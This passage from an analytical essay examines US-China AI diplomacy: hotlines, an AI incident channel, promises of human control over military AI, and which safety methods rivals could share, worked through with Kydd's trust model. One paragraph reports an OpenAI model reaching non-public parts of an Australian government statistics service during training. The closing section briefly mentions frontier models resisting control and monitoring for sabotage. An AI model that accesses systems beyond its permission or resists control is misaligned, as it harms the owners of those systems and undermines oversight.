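| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Attending | Both sides | Practical arrangement |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | A person makes every decision to launch | Almost nobody outside the command system | Cheap talk |
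| Agreement to restart talks, May 2026 | Holding them | Both sides | Cheap talk until the talks began |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Regular meetings, ideally of officials who can negotiate | Both sides | Practical arrangement |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Prompt warning of serious incidents | The other side, if it discovers the incident some other way | Practical arrangement, not known to be working |
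| Military crisis memorandum, promised September 2026 | Signing it, then answering calls | Both sides | Practical arrangement |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | A person takes part in each major action | Almost nobody outside the armed forces | Cheap talk |

None of the steps is a costly signal in Kydd's sense, because a greedy government would have lost very little by taking any of them.

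The American and Soviet governments moved faster in 1963. They signed the hotline agreement on June 20, and the line opened ten weeks later, on August 30. Ten weeks after the Washington summit of 2026 was early December. The comparison is slightly unfair to the United States and China, because the 1963 line needed only machines and operators, whereas an AI channel also needs a definition of what to report. Equipment is not the obstacle this time. According to an article in Lawfare, the United States and China have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a military telephone link since 2008.

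### What is a promise of human control worth?

Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement in more than one way. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human. A general who ordered an attack by a hundred drones that choose their own targets would break the first version but not the last, because a human started the operation.

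"Involved" is also vague. An officer who has thirty seconds to approve an AI system's recommendation is involved, but may do little more than press a button. An outsider watching the missile launch couldn't tell whether a person had considered the decision for an hour or a machine had made it.

So the promise can barely affect trust. If a Chinese official whose trust in the United States is 0.30 thinks a security-seeking American government would make the promise with probability 0.95 and a greedy one with probability 0.90, the official's trust rises only to 0.31. The official might also remember that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic that spring, after the company refused to drop a contract term against autonomous warfare. A government could consistently reject a limit from a supplier and accept the same limit from a president, but Beijing would have some reason to wonder how seriously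 the Pentagon took the limit.

The promise could still be true, and in the nuclear case it probably is, because few leaders would want to let a machine start a nuclear war, whatever they intended to do to their rivals. Each government can therefore be fairly confident that the other will keep it, without learning anything about the other's goals. That confidence is useful in a crisis, when a commander who believed the other side had automated its missiles might fire first. Governments can be less confident about conventional weapons, because an army that lets drones choose targets can react faster than one that doesn't, and the advantage grows if its opponent keeps the promise.

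### What can an incident channel do without trust?

The incident channel is more promising because it doesn't depend on good intentions. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. Australia is an American ally. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Beijing might well have taken it for an American attack. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, who works at the Tsinghua centre that held the track-two talks with Brookings, warns that AI failures may look like deliberate acts and that governments have little time to tell the difference because the failures happen so fast.

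A phone call could help, but an attacker could also call and claim that the intrusion was an accident. Suppose Chinese officials discover an intrusion and think there is an 80% chance that it is accidental. They expect Washington to report 90% of real accidents and to falsely describe 50% of its attacks as accidents.

| Assumption | Chance of an accident if Washington calls | If it doesn't call |
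|---|---|---|
| 90% of accidents reported, 50% of attacks disguised as accidents | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 90% of accidents reported, with details that only 10% of attackers could fake | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 50% of accidents reported, 50% of attacks disguised as accidents | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A call helps most if it includes details the other side can check, such as the time the test began and the addresses the model used. The channel is useless in the bottom row, because a call is as likely to follow an attack as an accident.

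The right-hand column shows that once a government expects to hear about accidents, silence begins to look like guilt. If Beijing expected Washington to report nine in ten accidents, but Washington reported only half because it lacked a clear threshold, Beijing would misread many harmless accidents. A channel that both sides trust but neither has properly staffed might therefore be worse than none. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that Washington and Beijing have not agreed on which incidents to report or how to react to a report, so one could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

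The American government would also have to know about the incident. A company's engineers would usually be the first to notice it, but they might take weeks to do so or prefer to fix it quietly. Stan reports that during talks before the September summit, Washington proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Limiting alerts to such incidents would keep trivial faults out of the channel, but someone would have to judge whether an incident threatened national security before anyone knew what the model had done.

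Older hotlines have a mixed record. According to Lawfare, the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a Western Union messenger to send its telegrams home before 1963, and leaders later used the hotline during the Six-Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. American officials reportedly used the military link with China in 2020 to calm Chinese fears of an attack. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Historians can't easily measure what hotlines achieve, since most of the messages are secret and nobody can observe how a crisis would have gone without one.

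A refusal to answer also shows that a hotline can fail for political reasons. American officials tend to see crisis communication as a safety measure that both sides should maintain whatever else happens. Beijing has at times treated it as part of the wider relationship and withheld it when it objects to Washington's conduct. If Beijing does the same with AI incidents, the channel will be least reliable during a crisis.

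### Do the two governments' positions reveal their intentions?

At first sight, Xi seems more cooperative than Trump. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump in September that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July, when China and 28 other countries also formed an organisation for AI cooperation. China's foreign ministry has repeated that Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

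The Trump administration wants a limited dialogue with China on AI, not global rules. Before the September talks, Trump wrote that he wished to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed any global regulation that might control or stifle AI, though he allowed that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance". In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that he expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

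However, each leader's position is what we would expect from his country's place in the race, whatever its goals. By one estimate in *Deep mutual distrust*, China has only a seventh of America's computing power. Whether greedy or security-seeking, a state that far behind would welcome rules that slowed the leader, and a state in the lead would resist them. Xi's call for coordination would be better evidence of China's goals if Beijing also offered to make a sacrifice, such as opening one of its own data centres. Trump's opposition would be more worrying if he also refused arrangements that required no sacrifice from the United States, but he has agreed to such arrangements.

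China's leaders also treat the United States as the main source of danger. In a September essay, China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, wrote that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. The American accusations of Chinese distillation that month seem to have narrowed what the summit could achieve.

Beijing has often asked Washington to relax chip controls in return for talking about AI, but a government adviser now says it may no longer feel the need to link the two. The adviser's explanation is that Chinese laboratories have released a series of impressive models since April, so China needs American chips less than it did. The risk of losing control of AI is also becoming harder for Chinese leaders to ignore. Dropping the demand would give up a bargaining tool, but it would not show that China is seeking security, because either reason would move a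 greedy government just as much.

### Does trust have to come before transparency?

In talks about nuclear weapons, Chinese officials have long said that countries need some mutual trust before they can be open with each other. China's arsenal was for decades much smaller than America's, and it was safer partly because the Americans didn't know exactly where it was. American officials usually argue that openness is how rivals begin to trust each other. The same disagreement has returned with AI. China is again behind, this time in computing power, and has more reason than the United States to fear that inspectors will find its weak points.

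Both sides seem to have a point, judging by the model from the earlier discussion of monitoring. A state needs trust of (1 + *s*)/2 to accept inspections that do it damage *s* by exposing secrets. Suppose the stronger side would lose 0.1 and the weaker side 0.5, so they need trust of 0.55 and 0.75. A monitoring system that clears 95 percent of compliant states and misses 20 percent of cheaters would raise trust in a state it clears from 1/3 to 0.70. At that level, the stronger side would accept inspections and the weaker side would refuse. The stronger side would wonder what its rival was hiding, though it might be only weakness.

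But the weaker side would accept the same system if its trust had started at 0.39 instead of 0.33, so on these numbers "trust first" is a reasonable and rather small demand. Reducing the damage would also work. If the inspectors learned less, so that *s* fell to 0.4, the weaker side would need only 0.70 and could accept immediately.

Specialists disagree about how far China and the United States can cooperate on AI without trust, but not along national lines. Xiao calls the lack of trust the core constraint on cooperation but wants the two countries to engage anyway, starting with technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, exercises that rehearse accidents, and agreed terminology. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, also suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hold back even that. Jiang Tianjiao, of Fudan University in Shanghai, is less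 hopeful. Before the September summit, Jiang expected little beyond a statement of principles and perhaps some unilateral steps, and thought that more concrete arrangements might need "some accident or crisis". The summit went slightly further by producing the incident channel, but, as Jiang had expected, it did not produce the joint working group.

Xiao expects small exchanges to build familiarity between experts and gradually reduce mistrust. Kydd's model gives less reason to expect this. If a greedy government would join a workshop on terminology as readily as a security-seeking one, even twenty workshops would not change how much the two governments trust each other. Familiarity may still help in ways the model leaves out. Experts who know each other know whom to call and can tell whether an answer is evasive or uninformed.

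### Cooperation without mutual trust

Yan Xuetong, a prominent Chinese scholar of international relations at Tsinghua, argued in *Strategic Cooperation without Mutual Trust* (2013) that China and the United States could cooperate on the basis of their interests alone, without first building trust. This includes what Yan calls preventive cooperation, in which two states whose interests conflict work together to keep the conflict from escalating. During the Cold War, for example, Washington and Moscow cooperated to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons while each aimed thousands of its own at the other.

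Yan's argument fits the model when a state gains from its own restraint. The trust threshold with a civilian cost *g* was (1 + *g*)/2. If restraint instead brings a benefit of 0.5, *g* is −0.5 and the threshold falls to 0.25. At a benefit of 1, the threshold is zero, and a state will hold back even if it is certain that its rival is greedy. This probably applies to keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and to stopping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, since neither government wants terrorists to have them, whatever it thinks of the other.

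This describes what the two governments have done since 2024 better than any theory of reassurance does. But the list of things each side would do anyway is short, and it leaves out most of what worries them about each other's military AI. Cooperation of this kind is also poor evidence of trustworthiness, since a greedy state would hold back too if it gained enough by doing so. Yan thinks trust may grow out of long cooperation, but that seems to require at least some occasions when one side could have gained by cheating and did not.

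### Which safety methods can rivals share?

Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices would have each side help a rival, which goes beyond what it would do anyway. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied earlier American efforts to help other nuclear states, including the Soviet Union, Russia and China, make their weapons safer. Ding finds that a simple technique can be shared as an idea, but a complex one requires experts to work closely together, and they may reveal how sensitive systems work.

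Permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, became riskier to share as their design changed. The early versions were fairly simple, and in 1962 a Pentagon official described the concept in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would hear it. The Soviets could build their own locks without seeing an American one. Later versions sat deep inside the weapon, and when China sought help with such locks in the 1990s, Washington refused, apparently because the details would have revealed too much about American weapon designs.

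Countries can give each other complex technical help if their experts trust each other. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories and worked together for years on protecting nuclear material. American and Chinese laboratories began a similar exchange in the mid-1990s, but it ended within a few years amid accusations in Congress that China had stolen nuclear secrets.

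Applied to AI, Ding's argument suggests roughly this order, from easiest to hardest.

| Safety method | What the recipient would need | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that a person must approve certain actions | The idea | Nothing |
| A common definition of an AI incident | A short document | Very little |
| General procedures for testing models before release | Written guidance | What the tester worries about |
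| Specific tests for skill in biology or hacking | The questions, and experts to interpret the answers | Dangerous knowledge and gaps in defences |
| Protecting a model from theft | Advice on particular computer systems | How the adviser protects its own |
| Monitoring a frontier model for sabotage | Joint work on the model itself | Its abilities and how its developer trained it |

Suppose an AI disaster in China would do 10 units of harm to the United States, and sharing a safety method would cut its probability from 5 to 3 percent. Sharing would then prevent 0.2 units of expected harm, so the United States should share any such method if the loss of secrets would do less harm than that. A definition or a testing procedure would easily meet this condition, but joint work on a frontier model, which would do perhaps 0.6 units of harm, would not. Trust matters little for sharing definitions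 and testing procedures, because a greedy China could do little harm with them.

Some methods may be easier to share than the table implies, because companies and academics publish a great deal about AI safety that Chinese researchers can read. For these methods, an official exchange adds little beyond explaining what the publications leave out. Other methods may be harder to share, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better weapon.

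The hardest methods would also matter most if frontier models began to resist control, and sharing them would take long contact like that between American and Russian scientists. American officials already allege that China sends spies to track-two meetings. On the Chinese side, officials who may only repeat prepared statements can't solve technical problems with anyone. Wang Yiwei, of Renmin University in Beijing, thinks the Communist Party might be ready to set up a "leading group" on AI, the kind of body it uses to centralise decisions that cut across agencies. The Americans would then at least know whom to talk to.
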